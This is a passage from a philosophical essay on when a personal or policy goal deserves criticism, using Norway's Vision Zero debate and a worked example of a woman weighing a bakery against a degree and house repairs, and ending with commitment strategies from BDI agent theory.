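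Elvik's calculation depends on how much income a country has to lose before one more person dies. Estimates from Norwegian data ranged from 25 million to 317 million kroner. Using the lowest estimate, he calculated that the programme would cause about 1,355 extra deaths a year. It would save 210 people on the roads, so the net loss would be about 1,145 lives.

The result depends heavily on the choice of the lowest estimate. At 25 million kroner per death, 1,355 deaths imply a loss of about 34 billion kroner a year. If it takes a loss of 317 million kroner to cause one death, the same 34 billion would cause about 107 deaths, and the programme would save about 103 lives overall. The programme would cause as many deaths as it prevents at about 161 million kroner per death, which is well inside the range of estimates. Elvik was right to say only that nobody could rule out a rise in total deaths.

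The causal link between income and death is also uncertain. Illness can make people poor as well as the other way round, and Elvik acknowledged that no study fully met the usual criteria for showing causation, though he thought the evidence favoured it on balance.

Defenders of Vision Zero reply instead that the goal doesn't require a government to put road safety above everything else, which would mean stopping all traffic tomorrow. A police force can aim at no killings without spending the whole national budget on preventing them. On this view, a government sets the goal first and compromises afterwards, and it treats each compromise as something to improve on when it can. This is a reasonable way to use the goal, but Claes Tingvall, one of the architects of Vision Zero, and Narelle Haworth took the position Elvik criticised when they wrote in 1999 that life and health can never be exchanged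 for other benefits. Someone who means that literally has no way to decide when to stop spending.

Elvik also made a stranger and less persuasive argument. If we aim for zero road deaths because as few people as possible should die, the same reason would support a "survival lottery", in which the state kills people chosen at random and gives their organs to patients who need them. But a government can want nobody to die on the roads without wanting to minimise deaths by every possible means.

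His argument about income is strongest against the last part of the programme. Elvik (1999) also compared five strategies for Norwegian road safety, and found that measures whose benefits exceeded their costs could prevent about 180 deaths a year, compared with 210 under the hypothetical programme. The two analyses may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the reduction would have been worth its cost. A critic who accepts all of Elvik's figures should therefore advise Norway to keep trying to reduce road deaths but stop short of the full programme.

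### Ana's other goals

Ana now remembers that she has two other goals. She would like to take a degree and to repair her house. She can commit 40 units in all to projects, on the scale she has used throughout. The values below are net of what she would spend, and the figure for the bakery assumes the stall that is never wrong:

| Goal | Units needed | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery, with the stall first | 30 | 13.75 |
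| Degree | 22 | 10 |
| House repairs | 18 | 6 |

The college and the builder both need an answer this month, so if Ana chooses the bakery she must set aside the full 30 now, even though she may not spend it all. Each goal is worth pursuing by itself, and the bakery is worth the most and is narrowly the best value per unit. But if she chooses it, the 10 units left over won't pay for either of the others. The degree and the repairs together need exactly 40 and are worth 16. Although the bakery passes the test when judged alone, it fails when compared with the other two goals together, because choosing it would leave her 2.25 worse off.

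A person who considers her goals one at a time will miss this. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a 2025 replication of seven older experiments, calls evaluating options separately "narrow" bracketing and evaluating them as a set "broad" bracketing. Ana needs to bracket broadly whenever her goals use the same resources.

The right answer also depends on how much she has:

| Units Ana can commit | Best choice | Net value |
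|---|---|---|
| 30 to 39 | Bakery | 13.75 |
| 40 to 47 | Degree and repairs | 16 |
| 48 to 51 | Bakery and repairs | 19.75 |
| 52 to 69 | Bakery and degree | 23.75 |
| 70 or more | All three | 29.75 |

With a budget of 39 units Ana should open the bakery, with 40 she shouldn't, and with 48 she should again, although nothing about the bakery changes. A critic who says the bakery costs too much is criticising a choice among several goals, so he needs to know her budget.

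He should also check whether Ana has to choose between the goals. If the college would hold her place until the end of the season, she could run the stall first. In the three cases out of four where the stall showed that the bakery would fail, she would still have 35 units, which is enough for the degree. That plan is worth 13.75 + 0.75 × 10 = 21.25, more than the degree and the repairs together. The business course could also justify the bakery by raising its value to 19 for 36 units, but only if the stall's results were always right. With the less reliable stall, the bakery and the course are worth 13.

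### Whose ranking is it?

The critic is still reasoning instrumentally when he compares Ana's ends with one another, because he uses her values, not his own. If she decides on reflection that a successful bakery is worth 120 to her, the plan with the stall is worth 18.75 and he has to withdraw the criticism.

Even people who deny that reason can judge ends usually accept this kind of criticism. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes the economist Maurice Allais, who held that "Ends are completely arbitrary" but made an exception for consistency. The critic needs only that exception to point out that Ana prefers the degree and the repairs to the bakery, can't have all three, and is about to choose the bakery. Hume would still allow her to choose the bakery if she knew this.

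Consistency can be hard to test, because people's rankings are less stable than they appear from Ana's numbers. Kim describes an experiment in which students chose between two job offers. One paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday and the other paid $36,500 with 5. Most chose the higher salary. The researchers also asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as good as the first offer. Most students named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first job. Kim concludes from many results like this that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them.

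If so, the critic may have no settled ranking to appeal to. Ana's bakery overtakes the other two goals if she values success at more than 109 instead of 100, and she could easily give either number depending on how the critic worded the question. A difference of 2.25 is therefore a weak reason to call her choice a mistake, although it is a good reason for her to compare the goals again in a different way. If the alternatives were worth 40, no plausible rewording of the question would make the bakery her best option.

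Timing can also affect the ranking, because people tend to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it. Ana should therefore write down her values before she signs a lease. *Opportunity Cost Neglect Attenuates the Effect of Choices on Preferences* reports three experiments in which the gap in ratings between chosen and rejected options grew more when the rejected options had been explicit at the time of the choice.

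Kim also warns against asking for too much consistency. To rank every possible outcome against every other, a person would have to consider the world in more detail than anyone can grasp. Kim compares this to asking people to rank alarms that only dogs can hear. So the critic can fairly ask Ana to compare the bakery with the other things she would like to do with the same 40 units, but not to fit it into a complete plan of life.

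It is also not enough for Ana's goals to be consistent. Edvardsson Björnberg points out that an agent can avoid conflict by setting goals that are vague or that she would achieve anyway. Ana could remove her conflict by replacing her bakery goal with the goal of doing something with food one day, but she would lose most of the point of having a goal.

### An agent with only one end

Suppose Ana wanted a bakery and nothing else. She would have no use for her savings except to spend them on it, and she would not mind losing her friends. Everything she gave up would then be worth nothing to her, so her break-even probability would be 0 / 100, or zero. She could sacrifice everything for the smallest chance of success and still pass this test.

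If the bakery is all she wants, we could still criticise her for wasting something it needs. If opening this year gives her a 0.25 chance of success and saving for another year would give her 0.35, opening now lowers her chance by 0.10. But a drawback counts against a plan only if it makes the bakery less likely. Exhaustion would count, for example, if tired bakers burn bread.

An uncomfortable consequence is that a fanatic is harder to criticise than someone who cares about her family and garden, because the more things a person cares about, the more ways a goal can require too great a sacrifice. Anyone who thinks the fanatic is wrong to neglect his children has to make the moral criticism that they matter whether or not he cares about them, which may well be true.

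People who claim to have only one end rarely do. A critic can ask a single-minded baker whether she would give up her sight or her sister for the business. If she hesitates, she has another end, and the critic can ask how much of it she is willing to lose. Organisations can come closer to having only one. An agency whose only target was the number of road deaths would have no reason of its own to count the deaths from other causes that worried Elvik. The government that set the target would have a reason to count them, because it also wants to prevent deaths from heart disease.

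### Ends that cannot be ranked

Suppose that the bakery would take up the evenings Ana spends with her father, who is ill. She can't say that the bakery matters more to her than those evenings, or less. Nor does she value them equally, because then a slightly cheaper lease would be enough to make her prefer the bakery, and it isn't. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they use it to show that two ends can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

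The cost test gives no overall answer for ends like these. Ana would lose something important whichever she chose, but the critic has no common scale on which to show that she had lost too much. So neither choosing the bakery nor staying with her father is a fault.

The test still rules some things out. If she could keep more of the evenings by hiring a student to close the shop, at no loss to the bakery, she would have no excuse for refusing. She should also be careful about changing her mind. She might give up a good lease to be with her father, and a month later give up the evenings for a worse lease on the same shop. Neither decision goes against her ranking, but together they leave her with a lease she thinks is plainly worse than the one she gave up. Edvardsson Björnberg thinks conflicts between goals are especially troublesome when the agent has no clear principle for prioritising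 one of them. Even an arbitrary rule, such as keeping three evenings a week free, would stop Ana from going back and forth.

The philosopher John Dewey argued in *Educational Values* (Owl Eyes), a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), that we can't rank things we value for their own sake until we have to give one up to keep another. The choice then establishes an order of preference. This is a good description of what often happens. But if Ana's ranking forms only when she chooses the bakery, the critic can't use it to show that she should have chosen differently.

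### Dewey and the roast pig

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) Dewey went further and argued that people judge ends partly by judging the means to them. He illustrated this with a story from the essayist Charles Lamb. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners burn their fingers touching the scorched animals, lick their fingers and discover the taste of roast pork. After that, whenever they want pork, they shut pigs in a house and set fire to it.

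Dewey discussed Charles Lamb's story of villagers who burn down their houses to get roast pork. He observed that if an end's value did not depend at all on the means, there would be nothing ridiculous about this, since the villagers get the pork they want. Their behaviour is absurd because of what they destroy, so people can't decide whether roast pork is worth pursuing without considering how they would get it. Dewey also rejected the idea that an end is where things stop. Once people attain an end, it becomes a condition of whatever happens next, and the villagers still need somewhere to sleep after they have eaten.

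The usual objection is that pointing out a goal's cost leaves the agent's final ends unchanged. A villager who burns down houses to cook pork may stop when he learns that the pork isn't worth a house, but he needn't think it tastes any worse. He regrets losing the house only because he wants shelter, which is another of his ends. A villager who cared only about pork, and had an endless supply of houses, would have no reason to stop.

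Dewey could answer that the villager's opinion of pork may change too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he thought people should test their value judgments by finding out whether living by different ones gives more satisfactory results. After a winter without shelter, the villager might like pork less. But whether the villager finds a result satisfactory depends on what they want, so this test also relies on ends they already have.

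The objection is right about final ends, but it barely weakens the cost test. If the villager can get roast pork only by burning his house down, he has a reason to drop the goal, even if he still wishes for pork. If someone invents the oven, he can adopt the goal again.

### Do people notice what they give up?

People often don't think about the other uses of their money and time, although all of this assumes that they do. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 150 students whether they would buy a film on DVD for $14.99. Half were told that the alternative was not to buy it, and the others that it was to keep the $14.99 for other purchases. The two alternatives mean the same thing, but 75 per cent of the first group chose to buy the film and only 55 per cent of the second.

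The experiments began when one of the researchers went shopping for a stereo. He had spent nearly an hour unable to choose between a $1,000 model and a $700 one when the salesman asked whether he would rather have the cheaper one and $300 worth of CDs. He bought the cheaper one at once. He could have worked out the $300 difference himself, but he hadn't thought about what it would buy.

People can overlook what else their money could buy even when they weigh up a purchase carefully. Frederick and colleagues asked students to list the advantages and disadvantages of two stereos before choosing one. Only 13 per cent mentioned anything else they could buy, compared with 30 per cent of those who were reminded that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300. The reminder also made students more likely to choose the cheaper stereo. For another group, describing the same difference as spending $300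 more on the better stereo had no significant effect. So it seems to matter that people think of the $300 as theirs to use for something else, not just that they notice the difference in price.

The effect is probably smaller than these experiments suggested. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments with 12,093 participants. On average, a reminder changed the odds of choosing an option by a factor of 1.48, or 1.34 without the 2009 experiments. If 75 per cent of people would buy a film without a reminder, these figures imply that 67 to 69 per cent would buy it with one, rather than 55 per cent. Maguire and colleagues also found signs that researchers had not published studies with weak or opposite results, but these signs disappeared when the 2009 experiments were excluded.

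Nearly all the experiments involved imaginary choices, and more than half were about shopping. In the one 2009 experiment with real money, 88 students chose between a $10 mug and a $3.99 one, and a reminder raised the share choosing the cheaper mug from 40 to 60 per cent, a result on the edge of statistical significance. People deciding how to spend three years may not behave exactly like people buying mugs. They have more reason to think about alternatives, but they also have more of them to consider, and much of what they will spend is time. Frederick and colleagues suspected that people neglect other uses of their time even more than other uses of their money, because they feel they have plenty of time to spare.

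They also expected people on tight budgets to be an exception, since someone with little money has to give up one thing to buy another. But in later experiments, a reminder also made participants with low incomes much less willing to buy. Having only 40 units may not be enough to make Ana think of the degree.

Reminders of other uses for the money can also mislead. Frederick and colleagues found that telling people about the $300 had much less effect if the example of how to spend it was a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. A friend who wants Ana to open the bakery could ask whether she would rather leave her savings in the bank. That question makes the bakery look cheap by comparing it with a use she doesn't much care about. Someone who wants to know what the bakery costs her has to compare it with the degree and the house.

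## What alternatives did the agent fail to consider?

Ana already wanted the degree and the house repairs, so she only had to remember them, but she can't remember an alternative that has never occurred to her. Her goal could pass the first four tests even if she would drop it as soon as a friend suggested a better one.

She might have missed another way to achieve the purpose behind her goal. If she wants the bakery to be her own boss, she could bake wedding cakes at home, which might give her the same independence for far less than 30. Ordinary instrumental reasoning can correct this mistake, because she only has to ask why she wants the bakery.

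Ana might instead have overlooked another goal. Suppose she has never thought of teaching adults to bake. Thinking harder about how to get a bakery won't give her the idea, since teaching isn't a means to owning one. Yet she might prefer teaching if someone suggested it.

Or she might know every alternative but never have fully pictured what achieving her goal would be like. She imagines warm bread and grateful customers, but not getting up at three in the morning or filing tax returns.

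An agent can fail in any of these ways without making the kind of false supposition Hume required. If these failures are faults, it must be because thinking well about what to do includes using imagination as well as getting the facts right.

### Imagination as part of deliberation

Williams (1979) argued in *Internal and external reasons* that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating from motives she already has. He counted loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as motives, as well as desires. His account leaves her goals more open to criticism than Hume's does, because he understood deliberation broadly. It includes fitting several wants together by satisfying them in a sensible order, and deciding what would satisfy a vague want, such as the want for an entertaining evening.

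Williams argued that a person may think he has a reason to bring something about only because he hasn't imagined clearly enough what it would be like, and may lose the desire once he has. Williams also held that imagination can show a person new possibilities and give him new desires. So a critic who asks Ana to picture a baker's working day, or suggests that she teach adults, is still appealing to what she would want after thinking about it.

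If Ana thinks seriously about teaching adults and remains unmoved, the critic has to drop the suggestion. Henry James wrote a story about a similar case, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if no deliberation from Owen's own motives could lead him to enlist, calling him irrational for refusing is "bluff".

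It is hard to say when she has thought about it enough. Williams held that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* traces this partly to his view that imagination rather than rules guides deliberation, and gives his position a qualified defence. Williams was happy with the vagueness, but it is awkward for anyone who has to judge a goal, because Owen's family could always reply that he would want to enlist if he imagined it properly.

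Williams's remarks about unknown facts suggest a way to limit this criticism. He thought a fact someone doesn't know can give her a reason now only if it is fairly closely connected to what she is doing. Otherwise, we should say only that she *would* have a reason if she knew. The same restriction seems right for alternatives. A critic can fault Ana for overlooking home baking, which any friend would quickly have suggested, but not for overlooking a kind of business that nobody has invented.

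Smith points out in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons* that Williams requires a person both to know the relevant facts and to imagine fully and accurately what the outcome would be like. Smith finds it puzzling that a theory most readers take to be anti-rationalist gives knowledge and imagination separate roles. Whatever this implies for Williams's theory, a person can know the facts and still fail to imagine the outcome. Ana may know that bakers get up at three, for example, but have no idea how she would feel about it by her second winter in the job.

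### Desires that fade on closer inspection

Richard Brandt turned a similar thought into a test of desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He imagined a person repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, with nobody praising or blaming her. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational otherwise. Brandt expected the process to weaken desires that rest on false beliefs or a few untypical experiences, and desires exaggerated by deprivation in childhood.

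Piper's *Brandt's Instrumentalism* reports that Brandt admitted we can't hold every feature of several options in mind at once, or even hold them there equally. He advised doing the best we can, but a partial attempt could be worse than none. If Ana spends a week picturing the bakery in detail and barely thinks about the degree, her comparison may end up more distorted than when she started.

Allan Gibbard raised a different problem. Someone who dwelt vividly on how people's bodies digest food might lose all desire to dine in company, even though wanting to isn't irrational. David Velleman added that there are many vivid ways to represent the same facts. A film about a bakery and a page of its accounts could both be accurate yet leave Ana with different desires.

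These objections seem to me too strong for Brandt's test to stand as a definition of a rational desire.

They matter less if a critic uses the test only to find out what Ana has overlooked. If her desire for a bakery fades when she thinks about getting up at three, that counts against the bakery, because getting up at three is part of having one and she can see the change as a correction. If it fades because she has been reading about flour mites, she can reasonably wait for the feeling to pass.

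### Outcomes that nobody can picture in advance

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) challenges the assumption that people can picture success. Someone who has never tasted a durian can't work out the taste from descriptions. Paul argues that some major decisions lead to experiences that people likewise can't imagine beforehand, and that these experiences may also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Before the birth, a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't assign it a value and compare it with remaining childless.

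If Paul is right, a critic can't fault the woman for failing to imagine what nobody in her position could imagine. The critic could reply that she can ask other parents or look at research on how satisfied they are. Paul thinks relying on this alone would mean deciding about her own life as if it were a stranger's. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

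Another reply, which Richard Pettigrew has developed, is that an agent who doesn't know how much she will value an outcome can treat this like any other uncertainty. Suppose Ana thinks that owning a successful bakery is equally likely to be worth 140 or 60 to her. The average is still 100, so the plan with the perfect stall is still worth 13.75, and she should still prefer the degree and the repairs at 16. But if she knew which figure was right, she could do better:

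- At 140 the bakery plan is worth −5 + 0.25 × (140 − 25) = 23.75, so she would choose it.
- At 60 it is worth −5 + 0.25 × (60 − 25) = 3.75, so she would choose the degree and the repairs.

On average she would get (23.75 + 16) / 2 = 19.875, which is 3.875 more than she gets by choosing now. If a fortnight's work in someone else's bakery would settle the matter, it is worth doing for anything less than 3.875.

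Trying a goal out first helps with most careers, but not with Paul's central case, because nobody can try out parenthood for a fortnight. A fortnight of getting up early is better evidence of what it is like than a month of imagining it. *Deliberative imagination* rightly points out that imagination can mislead people as well as help them decide. Failing to picture what success would be like is a fault when the agent could reasonably have found out more.

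### Options that never make the list

Nozick argues in the closing section of *The Nature of Rationality*, on imagination, that choosing well from a list of options does little good if the list leaves out the good ones. A University of Vermont summary of an earlier chapter describes a related problem, in which a series of small improvements leads to a point where every further small step makes things worse, though a much better option lies further away. Ana could compare ovens, leases and flour suppliers until she had the best possible plan for a bakery, without finding out that she would rather teach.

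In his last pages, Nozick also asks whether people can devise a social system in which those with traits other than rationality can flourish. Ian Hacking, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, rejected the evolutionary story around this passage, but the point about lists of options doesn't depend on that story.

*Practical Imagination and its Limits* argues that an agent's values, ends and demands for consistency can't fully explain why some options never occur to her, and that much depends on the story she tells about who she is. For example, if Ana thinks of herself as a teacher who is getting out of teaching, a job teaching adults is unlikely to come to mind. Adam Morris and colleagues found in 2021 that people tend to think first of options that have generally been good in the past, and only then judge how well they suit the present case. This habit is efficient in familiar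 situations, but choosing a new career is an unfamiliar one.

Organisations also overlook alternatives. Chip and Dan Heath report in *Decisive* (2013) that of 168 management decisions collected by Paul Nutt, only 29 per cent involved more than one alternative. Decisions about whether to do a single thing failed 52 per cent of the time in the long run, compared with 32 per cent when there were at least two alternatives. The extra option may not explain the whole gap, since managers with time to find one probably had more time for everything else.

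### What people forget that they want

An agent may also overlook some of what she wants from a decision, which makes her less likely to think of options that would provide it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in an important choice. The students then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of about 30, and matched these to the ones they had written.

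| Choice | Students | Ticked as relevant | Already listed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The first two groups had already chosen a school. The third was choosing internships at the time and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but still missed more than half.

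Many of the missing objectives were important to the students. Among the full-time students, 71 per cent had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10 per cent had missed the most important one. The figures were 79 and 35 per cent for the executive students, who ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, against 7.4 for those they had listed.

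Some students may have ticked objectives just because they were listed, but Bond and colleagues doubt this because students rated the objectives they ticked so highly. To check that the internship students were paying attention, the researchers also included an objective nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9. They acknowledge that the studies don't show that students made worse choices because they had left out objectives. Someone who forgets to write down "enjoyable" may still turn down a dull internship when she sees it.

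Keeney had found something similar when he interviewed 12 executives at Seagate, a maker of disc drives, about the aims of its new software company. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but on average each named only 14, or 36 per cent. The executives later agreed as a group that the combined list was right. That is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because the executives did not say individually which of the 39 they endorsed.

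A follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), found that people don't think broadly enough about the kinds of thing that matter to them, or deeply enough within each kind. In three experiments, people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they saw category names, or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. Showing them sample objectives helped less. Johannes Siebert and Keeney later found that objectives can prompt people to think of more and better alternatives. So Ana might write "money", "health", "family" and "daily work" at the top of a page, fill in each column, and then look for other ways to get what she has listed.

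More options don't always lead to a better choice, though. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players scenes from a match and asked what the player with the ball could do. Their first idea was usually better than their later ones, and players who came up with more ideas tended to make worse final choices. But experienced players have seen thousands of similar attacks, whereas Ana has never chosen a second career, so she has less reason to trust her first idea.

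### When may she stop looking?

The possibility that an agent may have overlooked something better is not enough to fault their goal, because a critic could say the same of any goal.

A choice isn't irrational merely because there was a better alternative. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, takes an example from John Pollock. An immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that, whenever he drinks it, he would have done better to wait another day. But if he always waits for that reason, he will never drink it. To show that a choice was irrational, the critic has to show that the agent stopped looking too soon.

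Sometimes this is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that Ana can examine new ways to use her 40 units, that each costs 0.5 to examine, and that each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 25. If the best option she has so far is worth *b*, the next one will beat it with probability (25 − *b*) / 25. When it does, it will be better by (25 − *b*) / 2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more look:

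(25 − b)² / 50

She should look again as long as (25 − *b*)² / 50 is more than 0.5. It equals 0.5 when *b* is 20, so she should keep looking until she finds an option worth at least 20.

The bakery, at 13.75, isn't good enough for her to stop looking. Another look gives her a 0.45 chance of finding something better, by 5.625 on average, so it is worth about 2.53 and costs 0.5. The degree and the repairs aren't good enough either, because another look is still worth 1.62 when she has a plan worth 16. But if the college agrees to hold her place while she runs the stall, she has a plan worth 21.25. Another look is then worth only 0.28, which is less than it costs, so she can stop.

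One option in five will be worth 20 or more, so on average Ana will have to examine five, at a total cost of 2.5. The one she accepts will be worth 22.5 on average, which leaves her with 20 after subtracting that cost. A run of bad options is no reason to lower her standard, because in this example the value of the next option doesn't depend on the earlier ones.

Under this rule, the critic must also either name a better option or argue that looking for one was easy enough and promising enough to be worthwhile. Suppose Ana stops at 21.25 and later hears of something worth 24. There was a better option all along, and she may now have a reason to switch. But she wasn't careless, because by her own figures she had looked for long enough.

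The advice depends on the figures. If each option cost 3 to examine, her standard would fall to about 12.8 and the bakery would be good enough. If no option could be worth more than 15, another look would gain her only about 0.05. If someone else might take the lease while she is looking, she has to count that risk as part of the cost.

### Settling for good enough

Most people don't know how good the options they haven't seen are likely to be. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that theories of rational choice require more information and calculation than people can manage. He thought people usually set a standard for what is acceptable, take the first option that meets it, and raise or lower the standard as they find out how easy it is to meet. He called this "satisficing". He and James March compared it to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to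 sew with, instead of searching the whole stack for the sharpest one.

Schmidtz defends satisficing by looking at a person's life as a whole. Someone hunting for a house also has a job, friends and perhaps children, and every weekend she spends on viewings is one she can't spend on them. Calculating exactly when another viewing stops being worthwhile takes effort too, and for something like toothpaste the calculation wouldn't be worth the effort. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw did, so he bought it and stayed.

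Schmidtz thinks this works best for people who know exactly what they are looking for. Others may do better to set a time limit and then take the option they like best. Ana is in between, so she could give herself two months but stop earlier if she finds something that would let her work for herself, keep her evenings and pay the mortgage. If she finds it almost immediately, her standard may have been too low.

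Satisficing justifies ending a search, but not taking the worse of two options you know you have. Michael Slote had argued that a person with modest wants may rationally take the worse one. Schmidtz replies with a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 for her house at the same time, and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so that can't be her reason for taking the smaller one. Ana is in the same position with the bakery at 13.75 and the degree and repairs at 16. She can't defend choosing the bakery by saying that it is good enough, though she could if she had searched for as long as was sensible and never thought of the others.

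### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting things because they can't have them. Elster called the result an adaptive preference. The change happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate effort to want less, such as a Stoic's.

This is the opposite of Ana's error. She may be pursuing a goal because she hasn't thought of anything better, while the fox has dropped a goal, or never formed it, because it looked out of reach. The fox's error is also harder to detect, because a person who pursues a bad goal will eventually run into trouble, but nothing reminds her of a goal she never had.

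Martha Nussbaum describes a woman called Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for years. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them, but she didn't protest because she saw this as the way things were. If a critic had asked what she wanted from her work, she might not have mentioned promotion, and every goal she did mention could have passed the other tests.

Careless use of the feasibility test can produce the same result. A sixteen-year-old asks herself whether she could become a doctor, thinks of her family's income and answers no. A more accurate answer would be that it's expensive and that she doesn't know about scholarships. Because she has called it impossible, she has no reason to find out about them, and by the age of twenty she says that medicine never appealed to her. She dropped the goal at the first question, so nobody asked how likely she was to succeed,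 what she would have to learn or what it would cost.

A want can fade in this way without any loss. Donald Bruckner has argued that acting on adaptive preferences can be rational, and a retired ballerina who has come to prefer gardening doesn't need anyone to revive her old ambition. To tell whether a preference is adaptive, Elster suggested looking at what the person is free to do. If she could have the thing and still doesn't want it, her lack of interest can't be due to its being out of reach. He also noticed that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances do, whereas someone who has tried both options and learned which she likes will usually keep her preference.

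Ana can apply a rough version of this to herself. If she says that she never wanted a shop in the city centre, a friend can ask whether she would take one rent-free. If she says yes at once, the rent put her off, and rents can change. Better still, she can write down what she wants before she asks whether any of it is possible. If something on the list isn't feasible, she can note what blocks it and keep it as a wish, as Aristotle would have allowed, until the obstacle is gone.

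Low expectations can spoil satisficing in the same way, because what people consider good enough depends partly on what they expect to get. Schmidtz worries mostly about rising expectations, which can stop people from seeing how well their lives are going, but falling expectations are just as dangerous for someone deciding when to stop looking. If Ana's last three ideas failed, she may accept the fourth because she no longer believes that anything better exists. She should check whether she has evidence for that or is only tired.

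## What to do with a goal that fails a test

A failed test gives Ana a reason to reconsider her goal, but she doesn't have to drop it. She could instead lower it, postpone it, restate it, keep it as an ideal or gather more evidence. The right response depends on what is wrong with the goal:

| What is wrong | What to do first |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reach it or get nearer to it | Drop it |
| Nobody can fully reach it, but getting nearer is worthwhile | Keep it as an ideal and set nearer targets |
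| Its description is vague or contradicts itself | Restate it |
| Something blocks it for now | Postpone it |
| Success is too unlikely | Gather cheap evidence, then go on or drop it |
| The agent lacks an ability she could acquire | Postpone it and learn |
| The highest level costs more than it adds | Lower it |
| Other goals would give her more for the same resources | Drop or postpone it |
| She may have overlooked something better | Look at some alternatives |

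A response that helps with one fault may not help with another. If Ana can't price a loaf, aiming for a smaller bakery won't help, because she would lose money there too. If her town has stopped issuing licences until the spring, a business course won't get her a licence any sooner.

Postponing a goal makes sense only if the agent can say what she is waiting for, such as the council's decision or a certain sum in the bank. If Ana can't name anything that would make her start again, she has dropped the goal without admitting it. She may then keep saving for it when she could be paying for the degree.

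Lowering a goal is sensible when failure shows that the old level required too much sacrifice, but a single bad result may only be bad luck. *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?* (Theobald, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes revising a goal after such results as a central but poorly understood part of how people regulate their own behaviour.

A utopian goal that fails a test can often reasonably be kept as an ideal. *Sustainable Goals* (2014), a thesis on long-term goal-setting, argues that in areas such as climate change adaptation, it may be very difficult to adjust goals to known abilities, and somewhat unrealistic goals can have important functions.

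### Why stable intentions are useful

Michael Bratman argued that people need fairly stable intentions because they have limited time and attention. Once Ana has decided to open a bakery, she can choose an oven, and her sister can arrange to work there on Saturdays. If Ana reconsidered the decision every morning, neither of them could make plans that depend on it.

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani explains that on Bratman's account people also use their intentions to narrow down their options. They normally ignore options that conflict with their plans, but they need to make exceptions. In Cariani's example, someone has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a musical in New York when one of her favourite artists announces a concert in Washington. She may have good reason to reconsider, and may still choose New York after doing so. If she chooses the concert,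 she will have to cancel the hotel.

Cariani therefore separates reconsidering an intention from revising it. A critic who shows that Ana's goal fails a test has given her a reason to reconsider it. To show that she should give it up, the critic must also show that something else would be better once she does.

### Reasons that can outweigh a fault

In *Setting and Revising Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2016) uses Bratman's theory to ask when an agent has sufficient reason to change a goal. She divides the reasons for reconsidering a goal into those about achievability and those about desirability. Impossibility, poor odds and lack of ability affect whether Ana can achieve her goal. The goal's cost and the alternatives to it affect how desirable it is compared with everything else she could do.

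A change in Ana's beliefs about either gives her what Edvardsson Björnberg calls a prima facie reason to reconsider, but pragmatic, moral or symbolic considerations may outweigh it. One pragmatic consideration is that other people plan around an agent's goals. If a government changed its emissions target every year, energy companies would struggle to decide what to build. Ana would have a moral reason to continue if she had persuaded a friend to leave a job to work for her. And a government that abandoned Vision Zero might seem to be saying that some deaths don't matter, even if it kept building the same roads.

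These considerations can't make an unreachable goal reachable. If Ana can't get a licence, she owes her friend help finding another job, and she has no reason to keep fitting out the shop. They matter more when the goal's fault is small. The bakery would leave Ana only 2.25 worse off than the degree and the repairs, and a promise to a friend could easily outweigh that.

Edvardsson Björnberg also considers whether the size of the consequences should affect when someone is justified in believing that a goal is achievable. This idea is close to Morton and Paul's evidential threshold.

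### Formal rules for giving up a goal

Researchers who design artificial agents need an exact rule for when a program should stop pursuing a goal. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave an influential one. In their theory, an agent has a persistent goal of making *p* true if it meets three conditions:

1. It believes that *p* is not true now.
2. It has chosen that *p* will be true later.
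3. It will not give up that choice before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call this kind of commitment fanatical. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, which they treat as three separate states of an agent. They distinguish three strategies for keeping an intention:

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until |
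|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that it can |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

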